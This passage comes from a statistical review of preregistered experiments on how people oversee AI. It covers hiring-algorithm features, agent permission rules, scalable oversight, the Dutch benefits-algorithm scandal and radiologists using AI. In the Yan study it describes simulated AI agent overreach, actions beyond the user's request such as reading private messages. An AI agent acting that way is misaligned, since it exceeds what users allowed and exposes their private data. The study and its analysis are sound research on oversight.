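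The prediction therefore failed for the opt-out and has only weak support for the appeal. The failure is informative because the narrow interval rules out all but small differences. Each participant judged 16 systems, for a total of 30,704 judgments, and the researchers had set their target of about 1,400 participants partly with this interaction in mind. Because both features were in the plan, a reader would have noticed if the researchers had reported only the appeal.

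The researchers also asked whether these features become more valuable as errors become more common, as they would if applicants want them mainly to correct mistakes. A nonsignificant interaction would not show that their value stays the same, so the researchers planned an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible and required the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and 5.

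| Feature | Average effect (points) | Change as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% interval | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 15.6 | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The five-point limit is about a third of the appeal's average effect but nearly three-quarters of the audit's. The audit could gain almost half its average value as errors rise and still pass, so the result for the appeal is much more convincing. Still, registering the limit in advance shows that the researchers did not choose it to fit the intervals.

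Women valued human involvement 3.7 points more than men did (p = 0.003), but this comparison was not in the researchers' plan. They had planned to explore prior experience of being evaluated by AI, which made no detectable difference, and they added age and gender later. Multiplying the p-value by three, because they report three traits, gives 0.009, so the gender difference is probably real. But it is small compared with the total value of human involvement, which was 25 points for men and 29 for women. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 6 points, so an employer would have little reason to treat the two groups differently.

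Wang and colleagues list 13 differences or clarifications in a table comparing the preregistered plan with the paper. Some are only changes of wording, but others matter more, such as the added traits and the larger sample. The researchers say they recruited beyond the target as funding allowed and did not analyse outcomes while recruiting.

### Families of tests and missing margins

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending messages and making purchases. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Thirty-four people approved or refused every action. Another 44 decided only on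 actions that an AI reviewer had referred to them. The remaining 35 first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

Yan registered two directional predictions, that the rule-writers would spend less time than people who approved every action and that outcomes would match their earlier preferences better than under AI review. The data supported neither (p = 0.283 and p = 0.805). The plan called for the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. With two tests, 0.283 becomes 0.566.

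The more striking result was that rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with an AI reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). As a stricter check, Yan later applied the Holm correction to six tests together, including these two. The adjusted p-values were 0.009 and 0.068, so the second comparison was no longer significant, although its uncorrected interval excludes zero. Its significance depends on which tests are corrected together, which a plan should specify in advance.

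Rule-writers still let most of the required actions through, but Yan does not claim that they did as well as the others. The plan set no non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that would still count as "no worse". In the initial randomized sample, the rule-writers' completion rate was 0.7 points higher than under AI review, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.4. That result would have met a registered margin of 5 points. But anyone can choose a margin that fits after seeing the interval, so Yan was right not to make the claim.

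Registration also does not guarantee that groups stay randomized. After the initial recruitment, Yan added people only to the rule-writing group, to bring it closer in size to the others. These late additions make up 19 of the 35 rule-writers. The finding holds without them, with a gap of 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) between rule-writers and people who approved everything, although only 16 rule-writers remain.

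Yan's explanation for the weaker protection is exploratory. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 (67%) of the 199 overreach actions that the agent referred to them. The approval rate was 40% among people who had to decide on every action and 46% among those with an AI reviewer. The comparison is uneven because the rule-writers had already settled 46 other overreach actions with "allow" or "never". Counting all 245 actions removes this problem, and 148 of them (60%) went ahead. If the rule-writers had been asked about the 46 actions covered by "allow" or "never" and refused them all, their approval rate would still have been 54%. The selection of actions therefore does not fully explain the higher approval rate, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

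### An exploratory gain beside a registered null result

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can reliably check AI systems more capable than themselves. In the first, 192 people answered four hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could consult a chatbot whose initial answer was right on three of the four. A random half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

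The researchers had predicted that the arguments would improve accuracy overall and widen the difference between how far people moved towards the chatbot's right answers and how far they moved towards its wrong ones. The results supported neither prediction (p = 0.43 and p = 0.48). But in an unplanned analysis, people who read the arguments were more accurate when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The main text labels this analysis exploratory, but the abstract reports the gain without that label.

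The null result does not refute the exploratory one. The registered interaction concerned changes in confidence, measured in log-odds, while the exploratory analysis concerned correct answers. The registered test was also imprecise, since its estimate of 0.25 and p-value of 0.48 imply a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. That interval is wide compared with the baseline difference, where people moved only 0.71 further towards right answers than wrong ones. The researchers had calculated power to test whether people with the chatbot would beat the chatbot alone, not to test this interaction.

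The exploratory gain also has a weakness in how the researchers defined a wrong answer. They asked the chatbot each question directly before the experiment, but it sometimes answered differently in conversation. In 72 cases, people reached the right answer although the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had supported the right answer in conversation, so those people may have followed good advice. A repeat of the experiment should register accuracy when the chatbot is wrong as its main outcome, and classify cases by what the chatbot tells each participant.

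In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online after seeing an AI answer that was right 75% of the time. Half also received AI-written suggestions for checking it. The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (p = 0.19).

The researchers had planned two waves of recruitment, but they changed the pay and instructions between them. People in the second wave earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop their research early. Suggestions made people significantly worse on all three registered outcomes in the first wave, with 67 people, but not in the second, with 39. These results do not establish that better incentives removed the harm. One outcome was the improvement in the log-odds people gave to the right answer, which suggestions reduced by 0.27 in the first wave and increased by 0.02 in the second. If each wave was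 evenly divided, the standard error of that 0.29 difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 0.20, for a p-value near 0.15. The pay, the instructions and the people also changed together, so even a clear difference between waves would not show that pay caused it.

The plan was useful when two registered analyses of the same improvement in log-odds disagreed. A simple comparison of the two groups gave p = 0.09, while a more complex model of individual answers gave p = 0.010 for a harmful effect. The complex model allows people to differ in their overall level but not in how much they improve, which probably makes its p-value too small. Because the researchers had registered the simple comparison as primary, they could not choose between the two after seeing the results.

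Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who worked without AI help. This group was not in the plan, and its members were not randomly assigned. Their average accuracy was 73%, which the researchers call comparable to the others, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, and the researchers suggest that the value of AI help may vary substantially between individuals. A simpler explanation for the wider spread of unassisted scores is that anyone who just follows the AI scores 75%, which keeps assisted scores close together.

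An appendix lists the departures from both plans. One departure corrects a logical error in the registered model for the first experiment. Some of the fuller models then failed to converge. Researchers write plans before they have data to try them on, so some departures are unavoidable, and readers need to know about them.

### Does registration reduce selective reporting?

Many researchers are less open about their departures. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared 300 psychology studies with their registrations. The plans often lacked methodological detail, and researchers frequently deviated from them without disclosing it, mainly in data collection, statistical models and rules for excluding participants. These choices can make a subgroup result appear or disappear. An earlier audit, *Selective hypothesis reporting in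 psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), found that researchers commonly reported their registered hypotheses selectively, though less often in replications than in original studies.

The problem extends beyond psychology. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) brings together audits from five fields, in which about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once. The paper argues that a plan researchers feel free to adjust does not control false alarms, even when they follow it, because they might have departed from it if the data had looked different. This applies the forking-paths argument to the plan itself. It is a good reason to distrust the exact p-value, but a detailed plan still lets readers see which analyses the researchers added or dropped.

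Economists can register a trial without an analysis plan, so their field provides evidence on how much the detail matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading journals. They looked for an excess of results just past the significance threshold, which would suggest that researchers or journals had favoured significant results. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but articles with an analysis plan had a smaller excess around the 5% threshold.

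Only 83 of the articles were preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan, so the comparison is based on a small group. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write plans. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. They also call their own study exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted its plan before analysing the data.

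A prominent paper in favour of preregistration had the same problem. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings succeeded, and they credited practices that included preregistration and large samples. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the article said they had. The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence that these practices work in combination, but it does not show that preregistration fails.

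### Discoveries outside the plan

Strict plans can make researchers discard real discoveries. Trials run into unexpected dropout, new data become available, and researchers learn things in the field that they could not have known when they wrote the plan. Brodeur and colleagues add that detailed plans take time, which is harder on junior researchers and those with little assistance. Yan's most useful observation, that people mostly chose "ask" and then approved the overreach, came from an exploratory analysis. A ban on such analyses would have left researchers with a puzzling result and no clue to its cause.

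Most defenders of preregistration would allow unplanned analyses but ask researchers to label them, as Wang and colleagues did with gender. *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) goes further and proposes a statistical correction for unplanned estimates. It treats them as estimates that researchers report only when the data show a certain pattern, and adjusts the inference for that condition.

Suppose researchers would report a subgroup difference only if it were significant at the 5% level, and they find one 2.1 standard errors from zero. The usual p-value is 0.036. But if there is no true difference, 5% of estimates would be reported and 3.6% would be at least this large, so the probability of such a result among those reported is 0.036/0.05, or about 0.71. Under the same reporting rule, the gender difference in the hiring study would have a p-value of about 0.06 instead of 0.003. That correction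 would be too harsh for the hiring study, because its researchers also reported the traits that made no difference. But it shows why readers need to know which results researchers would have left out.

By splitting the sample, researchers can explore freely and still run a real test. They set aside a random half of the data, search the other half for subgroups, write down the comparison they want to test, and only then open the reserved half. Halving the sample makes every standard error about 1.4 times larger. If women really do value human involvement 3.7 points more than men, a reserved half of the hiring study would have only about a 57% chance of confirming the difference. Yan's sample of 113 participants is too small to split usefully, so a new experiment would be the better test.

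Registered reports reduce the incentive to find something significant. The journal reviews the introduction and methods and accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the results, so researchers who find a null average effect have less reason to search for a significant subgroup effect. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects that journals could also review unregistered papers without seeing the results. That is true, but reviewers who see the plan before the experiment is run can also ask for a larger sample or a better measure of the moderator.

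### Power and causes

Even a perfect preregistration does not make a small experiment more precise. In Yan's study, the difference in blocking between rule-writers and people who approved everything has a standard error of about 6 points. If Yan had registered a comparison of this effect between two equal groups of users, such as older and younger ones, the standard error would have been about 12 points. The experiment would have had 80% power only if the two groups' effects differed by at least about 34 points.

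Low power also makes a significant registered result less believable. Suppose half of the interactions that researchers register are real. With a 5% false-positive rate, about 94% of the significant results are real at 80% power, compared with 67% at 10% power.

Preregistration also does not show that an observed trait causes a difference between subgroups. Even if Wang and colleagues had registered gender as a moderator, readers would not know why women and men differ. The same applies to what people have seen their own institution do with AI.

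## Dutch civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal: does prior institutional exposure change oversight?

Prior institutional exposure means that, before an experiment begins, overseers have already seen their own institution use AI well or fail publicly with it. If this experience changes how people treat AI advice, an organisation that tested its reviewers before a scandal may need to test them again afterwards.

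The childcare benefits scandal gave researchers an unplanned chance to study whether prior institutional exposure changes oversight. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that took nationality as an input to flag benefit applicants as high-risk. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand, but the data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too. The tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary report "Unprecedented Injustice" came out in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

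Less than three weeks later, Dutch civil servants received a survey experiment on algorithmic advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021, *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*) had already run two experiments with ordinary citizens. They added civil servants because a journal's reviewers asked for them, and published all three experiments in 2022.

### The task and the two experiments with citizens

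Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so each participant chose one to let go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random half of participants that a machine-learning algorithm produced the scores, and the other half that consultants did. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

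The scores and the written assessments always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst assessment and sometimes had the best, so a participant who let this teacher go followed the score against the written evidence. The researchers based this design on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

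Automation bias means following automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Comparing an algorithm with consultants tests whether people defer to the algorithm more than they would to any expert who gives a number. In February 2020, in a sample of 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In March, among another 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. The combined odds ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.48, where 1 would mean no difference. Citizens are realistic participants here because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

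Unlike the Greek marking exercise, this task has no right answer. Someone who believes the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably follow the score, so a group that follows it less often is not necessarily better at oversight.

The March experiment also tested selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let this teacher go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name (odds ratio 1.50, interval 0.95 to 2.40, two-sided p = 0.083).

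Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this result significant because their one-sided p-value, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, is 0.042. They had registered the direction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible. But after a first wave of data, they dropped two of the four planned versions of the teachers' names and kept recruiting for the others. The plan also let them analyse the first 600 responses before deciding whether to collect more. Each look at the data makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance, and an ordinary p-value does not account for that. Among the 473 participants who correctly remembered both the source of the advice and the score of the teacher they chose, the odds ratio was 1.39 (p = 0.325).

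The result looks different when split by the source of the score. The intervals here come from the published counts:

| Source of the score | Followed it, Dutch name | Followed it, Moroccan name | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.0 | −5.2 to 7.1 |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | 6.7 | 0.9 to 12.5 |

Most of the difference comes from participants who believed that consultants had produced the scores. The interaction is not significant (p = 0.147), so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce selective adherence. But the researchers' conclusion that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice is also weakly supported, because the data for the algorithm alone are compatible with none.

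### What changed with the civil servants

The third experiment used an online panel run by a government-owned research programme, and 1,345 of the 3,294 civil servants invited took part. They followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' (roughly 5% against 9%; odds ratio 0.54, 0.34 to 0.83, p = 0.006). The effect of the teacher's name also reversed. Civil servants were less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name (odds ratio 0.57, 0.35 to 0.91, p = 0.020), and this effect was similar for both sources of advice (p = 0.480 for the interaction).

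To tell whether citizens and civil servants really differed, the two estimates need a direct comparison. Odds ratios are compared through their logarithms. For the teacher's name, the logarithm is 0.405 among citizens, with a standard error of about 0.236, and −0.562 among civil servants, with a standard error of about 0.244:

difference = 0.405 − (−0.562) = 0.967

standard error = √(0.236² + 0.244²) ≈ 0.340

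The difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.004). The same calculation for algorithmic advice, using both citizen samples, gives p ≈ 0.015. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the samples, although it could have made the contrast look larger than it is.

### The case for a scandal effect

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the scandal made civil servants more alert to biased algorithms and to ethnic discrimination. The scandal closely resembled the experimental task, since in both an algorithm gave a bad rating to someone from an ethnic minority and an official had to decide whether to act on it. A civil servant who had spent weeks reading about the scandal would have had good reason to hesitate over a low score for a teacher called El Amrani.

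Many participants had the scandal in mind. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, 33% of the civil servants named it, and many criticized it without being prompted. The explanation also accounts for both changes, since the scandal involved both an algorithm and discrimination. A general decline in trust in algorithms would explain only why civil servants followed the algorithm less.

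In 2020, before the scandal, 21% of the citizens who received algorithmic advice already knew that public bodies used algorithms, and they followed the advice about as often as the other citizens did (odds ratio 0.95). Among civil servants in 2021, the odds of following the advice were about half as high for those who knew as for those who didn't. By then, knowing about public algorithms may have meant knowing about one that had harmed people. But the difference between the two odds ratios has a p-value of about 0.15, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

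The researchers considered whether civil servants are less prejudiced, perhaps because of their training. They doubt it, since many studies have found discrimination among educated professionals, including public officials. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people can reduce their own racial biases when strongly motivated, as civil servants may have been in February 2021.

### What else differed between the samples

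The explanation compares people before and after the scandal, but nobody gave the task to civil servants before it. The two samples differed in many other ways:

| | Citizens, second experiment | Civil servants, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Recruitment | Commercial online panel | Panel linked to the government |
| Average age | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Women | 47.8% | 28.5% |
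| Higher education | 49.0% | 71.0% |
| Survey software | Qualtrics | A different program |
| Conflict between score and assessment | Modest or high | High only |
| Attention check | Yes | No |
| Preregistered | Yes | No |

The version of the task probably does not explain the reversal. The civil servants saw only the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written assessment. Among citizens who saw the same version, 24 of 194 let the teacher go when she had a Moroccan name and 16 of 213 when she had a Dutch one, an odds ratio of 1.74. That is even further from the civil servants' 0.57 (p ≈ 0.008 for the difference).

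The missing attention check is also an unlikely explanation. In the citizen experiment, the researchers excluded 318 of 1,222 people for failing the check or finishing in under three minutes, but the civil servants seem to have paid more attention even without a check. In the groups with advice from consultants, 82% of civil servants remembered the source, compared with 76% of citizens, and 93% remembered the score of the teacher they had chosen, compared with 77%.

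Age, sex and education are harder to rule out. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant interaction between these traits and the source of the advice among civil servants, but their estimates are too imprecise to support their inference that a more representative sample would have given similar results. The odds ratio for the interaction with sex has an interval from 0.25 to 2.12, so the algorithm label could have had a much stronger effect on women than on men, or a weaker one.

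A more serious rival explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The researchers promised anonymity, but the civil servants were answering a panel linked to their employer just after the government had fallen over discrimination. Some may have noticed the one Moroccan name among three and guessed what the survey was about. The scandal may have strengthened this tendency, and so changed their answers without changing how they do their jobs. An agency that wants fairer decisions needs to know whether their work changed too, and a single hypothetical choice cannot show that.

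The word "reversal" also depends on the borderline result among citizens. If the 3.7-point difference was due to chance and citizens treated both names alike, there was no bias for the scandal to correct. Civil servants would still have favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name, but that could be a long-standing habit in a profession with its own rules on equal treatment, which only a measurement from before the scandal could rule out.

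### What the familiarity result adds

Of the 1,345 civil servants in the sample, 498 said they had not known before the survey that public organisations used algorithms. In this group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.431). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this to suggest that the lower trust in algorithms was a response to the scandal and not a general attitude.

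That argument needs a comparison with the other 847 participants. The article's supplement contains a logistic regression from which their rates can be recovered. Among unfamiliar participants with advice from consultants, 8.8% followed the score, which is odds of 0.0965. Familiarity multiplies these odds by 0.96. The algorithm label multiplies them by 0.77 among unfamiliar participants and by a further 0.50 among familiar ones:

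familiar, consultants: 0.0965 × 0.96 ≈ 0.093, or 8.5%

familiar, algorithm: 0.093 × 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.036, or 3.4%

| Familiar with public algorithms? | Followed consultants | Followed algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (498) | 8.8% | 6.9% | about −2 points |
| Yes (847) | 8.5% | 3.4% | about −5 points |

If each group was split about evenly between the two sources, the effect among familiar participants is about 3 standard errors from zero, so it is significant in this group only. But the supplement also reports a test of the interaction, which is not significant (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.20 to 1.24, p = 0.138). The two effects differ by about 3 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 9 points in the direction the researchers expected to 3 points in the other.

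The experiment had little chance of showing whether prior exposure changes oversight. Only about 90 of the 1,345 civil servants followed the score. With so few, the interaction would have to be about 8 percentage points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Since fewer than 9% followed the consultants, an interaction that large would mean that the algorithm label stopped almost every familiar participant from following the score and had no effect on the rest.

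Familiarity with public algorithms is also a loose measure of exposure to the scandal. Nearly half of those who said they were familiar with such algorithms did not name the scandal as their example. Others may have followed the scandal in the news as a story about tax officials and ruined families, and truthfully answered that they had not known about algorithms in government.

If the scandal caused the changes, the teacher's name should also have a larger effect among people who were aware of the scandal. Anyone can check this because the data are in a public archive, but the same shortage of cases would make the estimate imprecise.

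### A moderator measured after the task

Participants answered the question about familiarity after they had chosen a teacher. Several earlier passages in the first experiment's questionnaire could have influenced their answers, and the later experiments largely repeated the first one's procedure. The algorithm group had read that government organisations regularly use self-learning algorithms, and the consultant group had read the same about consultants. Just before the familiarity question, participants were asked to complete a sentence about why government decisions based on algorithms can be unfair.

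The familiarity question asked what people knew before the survey began, but someone who has just rejected an algorithm's advice may more easily recall a case where an algorithm went wrong. The treatment could then affect who is in the familiar group, and comparisons within that group would no longer be randomized.

In an invented example, the source of the advice has no effect on anyone. Each group has 500 sceptics, who never follow a score, and 500 trusting people, who follow it 16% of the time. In the consultant group, half of each type say they are familiar with public algorithms. In the algorithm group, 80% of sceptics and 40% of trusting people say so, because the task reminds more sceptics of something they have read.

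| | Followed consultants | Followed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were familiar | 40 of 500 (8.0%) | 32 of 600 (5.3%) |
| Said they were unfamiliar | 40 of 500 (8.0%) | 48 of 400 (12.0%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

The algorithm label now seems to reduce trust among familiar participants and raise it among unfamiliar ones, although it has changed only how participants answer a later question. This kind of bias cannot create the overall difference between algorithm and consultants in the Dutch data, because that comparison includes everyone. It can distort the estimated difference within the familiar and unfamiliar groups.

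A first check is to compare the share of people who report familiarity in each group. In the invented example the shares are 60% and 50%, which would be a warning. Equal shares are reassuring but not conclusive, because the label could change some people's answers from no to yes and an equal number from yes to no.

Asking before the task avoids the problem, but a question about government algorithms may hint at the purpose of the study. It is better to ask some weeks earlier, in a separate survey that also covers other subjects. This is fairly easy with a standing panel of civil servants.

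### Why randomizing the advice is not enough

The researchers randomized the source of the advice but not familiarity, so even a perfect measure of familiarity, taken well in advance, would not prove the scandal explanation.

The explanation concerns a different quantity from the one that the experiment can estimate. Let Y(w) be a person's outcome with advice source w, where 1 is the algorithm and 0 the consultants, and let G be 1 for people who are familiar with public algorithms. The experiment can estimate how the effect varies between existing groups:

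E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = 1] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = 0]

The scandal explanation is about what would happen if the same people became familiar. Let Y(w, g) be the outcome when someone sets both the advice source and the person's familiarity. The causal moderation effect is:

E[(Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)) − (Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0))]

These two quantities are equal if familiarity is randomly assigned, or if familiar and unfamiliar people are alike in everything else that changes their response to the advice. Either condition rarely holds in practice. Suppose civil servants who work with data are wary of predictive scores, so the algorithm label makes them 8 percentage points less likely to follow the advice, while the label has no effect on their colleagues. Suppose also that data workers make up 60% of the familiar group, because they read about such systems for their jobs, and 20% of the unfamiliar group. The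 label then lowers the rate of following the advice by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points among familiar people and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points among unfamiliar people. That 3.2-point gap is about the size of the one in the Dutch data, but in this example, teaching unfamiliar civil servants about the scandal would not change how they respond to the label.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, education and type of work. To do this properly, they need to let the effect of the advice vary with each trait, not just add the traits to the regression as controls. In the example, a control for data work would account for data workers following scores less often overall, but not for their stronger reaction to the algorithm label. Researchers also can't adjust for traits that nobody recorded, such as a general distrust of official statistics.

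An agency that only wants to predict who will be cautious does not need to know why. But it does need evidence of causal moderation before it briefs everyone on the scandal in the hope of making them more careful.

### Other tests of prior experience

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied background in AI on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds, a yes-or-no question about familiarity would group together people with very different attitudes. Like the Dutch experiment,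 this one did not randomize people's background, which limits causal claims about its effect.

In a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc., the treatment effect did not vary detectably with prior experience with AI (p = 0.855). Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, assigned 388 employees, working in pairs, to different ways of using Microsoft Copilot. Some pairs followed a fixed protocol and later had training that presented the AI as a "thought partner", while others worked as they liked and had standard training. They measured experience in a survey before the experiment, which avoids the problem with the Dutch familiarity question.

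But the study could easily have missed a real difference. Farach and colleagues calculate that it has 80% power for average effects larger than 0.40 standard deviations. For a difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample, the threshold would be about 0.8, which is very large. In one figure, the effects appear to diverge among experienced employees. Farach and colleagues dismiss this as "noise" in the caption, but the data are too sparse to show whether it is. Attrition further weakens the comparison, since 55% of the treated employees and 37% of the others produced no document in the individual task. In addition, all the treated pairs worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning.

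The Gap experiment measured the quality of documents that people wrote with AI, not whether they caught its errors. Having used Copilot for a year is also a different kind of exposure from watching a government fall over its use of an algorithm. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the Dutch civil servants.

### Exposure that builds up during a study

Each Dutch participant made a single decision, so the experiments measured responses to a first use of the scoring system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that usually work well. They suggest this as one reason earlier research found automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day.

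Few trials take this into account. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they gain experience. They define four effects at a given point in a study. Suppose that reviewers have handled 100 cases and are about to handle the next one:

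| Experience over the first 100 cases | Next case | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI advice | No advice | 50% |
| Never had AI advice | Advice | 60% |
| Always had AI advice | Advice | 55% |
| Always had AI advice | No advice | 44% |

The immediate effect is the gain from receiving advice for the first time, 60 − 50 = 10 points. The habituation effect is the change as users get used to the advice, 55 − 60 = −5 points. These add up to the global effect, 55 − 50 = 5 points, which compares always having advice with never having it. The skilling effect compares experienced users who lose the advice with people who never had it, 44 − 50 = −6 points, which would suggest that the experienced users have lost some of their own skill.

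A short experiment on these reviewers would show a gain of 10 points, twice the benefit the organisation would get after 100 cases. If the habituation effect were −15 instead of −5, the advice would help at first and do harm later.

In many trials, reviewers see the advice on a random selection of cases. Each reviewer handles some cases with advice and some without, and what they learn from one kind affects how they handle the other. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates when reviewers become more deferential over time, start to ignore alerts, or gradually learn how far to trust the system. Randomly assigning each reviewer to see advice on every case or on none can estimate the global effect efficiently, but it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation.

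In the proposed "stepped double wedge" design, some reviewers always have the advice and some never do. A third group starts receiving it at randomly chosen times, and a fourth loses it at randomly chosen times. Researchers can then compare a reviewer who has just started receiving the advice with one who has had it for months, in the same week. If a scandal breaks during the study, the comparison remains fair because the news reaches both reviewers at once.

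The method assumes that a reviewer's decisions depend only on their own past exposure. That assumption may not hold in an office where people talk about the system's mistakes, so researchers might have to randomize whole teams.

### Designs that could test the scandal explanation

The most direct test would have a random half of civil servants read a short account of the benefits scandal before the task, while the rest read a neutral text of the same length. The researchers would also randomize whether the advice came from the algorithm or the consultants, as before. If the account makes people follow the algorithm less but does not change how they treat the consultants' advice, then reading about the scandal caused the difference. A third group could read about a government failure that involved no algorithm, to test whether any scandal makes officials more cautious.

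This design randomizes whether participants are reminded of the scandal, not whether they had ever heard of it. If everyone was already thinking about it, as may have been the case in February 2021, a reminder would add little. Reading about the scandal also makes the study's purpose more obvious, so participants could give the answer they think the researchers want.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 8% of people follow the score in every group except those who get both the reminder and the algorithm, where 4% do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this interaction, the researchers would need about 1,270 people in each of four groups, or roughly 5,100 in all. Asking each person to judge several sets of teachers would reduce that number, but judging earlier sets could affect how people judge later ones, so the researchers should randomize the order.

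A government that already surveys a panel of its staff could measure the effect of real events, such as scandals, by including the same task every year. Each year's task would go to a new random sample of the panel so that people do not become practised at it. When a scandal occurred, researchers would have a recent measurement from before it. Such a measurement would have answered the main objection to the Dutch study, that nobody knows how civil servants would have done the task in 2020.

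Comparing agencies would help to separate the scandal's effect from other changes in the same period. Suppose the algorithm label had no effect in any agency before a scandal, but afterwards it reduces how much staff follow advice by 6 points at the agency responsible and by 2 points elsewhere. The 4-point difference estimates the effect of direct involvement, provided that the agencies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A single survey after the scandal could not support this estimate, because tax offices and water boards employ different kinds of people. If the scandal is national news, staff everywhere will react to it, so the 4 points would understate its full effect.

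## Radiologists and bail judges: can we tell in advance who oversees well?

Familiarity with algorithms is one trait that might affect oversight. An employer choosing reviewers is more likely to look at seniority or specialist training, which are already in the personnel file. The employer could instead measure how well people decide with the system and choose those who do best. Research on radiologists and bail judges followed enough individual overseers to compare the two approaches.

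### How much radiologists differ

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI help. For each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, a radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the patient had it. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, gave its own probability for each finding. The researchers took the average answer of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. If that average was 80 for pneumonia and a participant said 65, the error was 15 points.

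Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, a random half of them with AI. The other 33 read all of their 60 cases both with and without AI, with two weeks between sessions. Because every radiologist worked under both conditions, the researchers could estimate the AI's effect on each one by subtracting their average error with AI from their average error without it. A positive effect means the AI helped.

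An effect estimated from a few dozen cases is noisy, so radiologists would seem to differ even if the AI affected them all equally. To separate real differences from noise, the researchers used the fact that the two add up:

variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + average squared standard error

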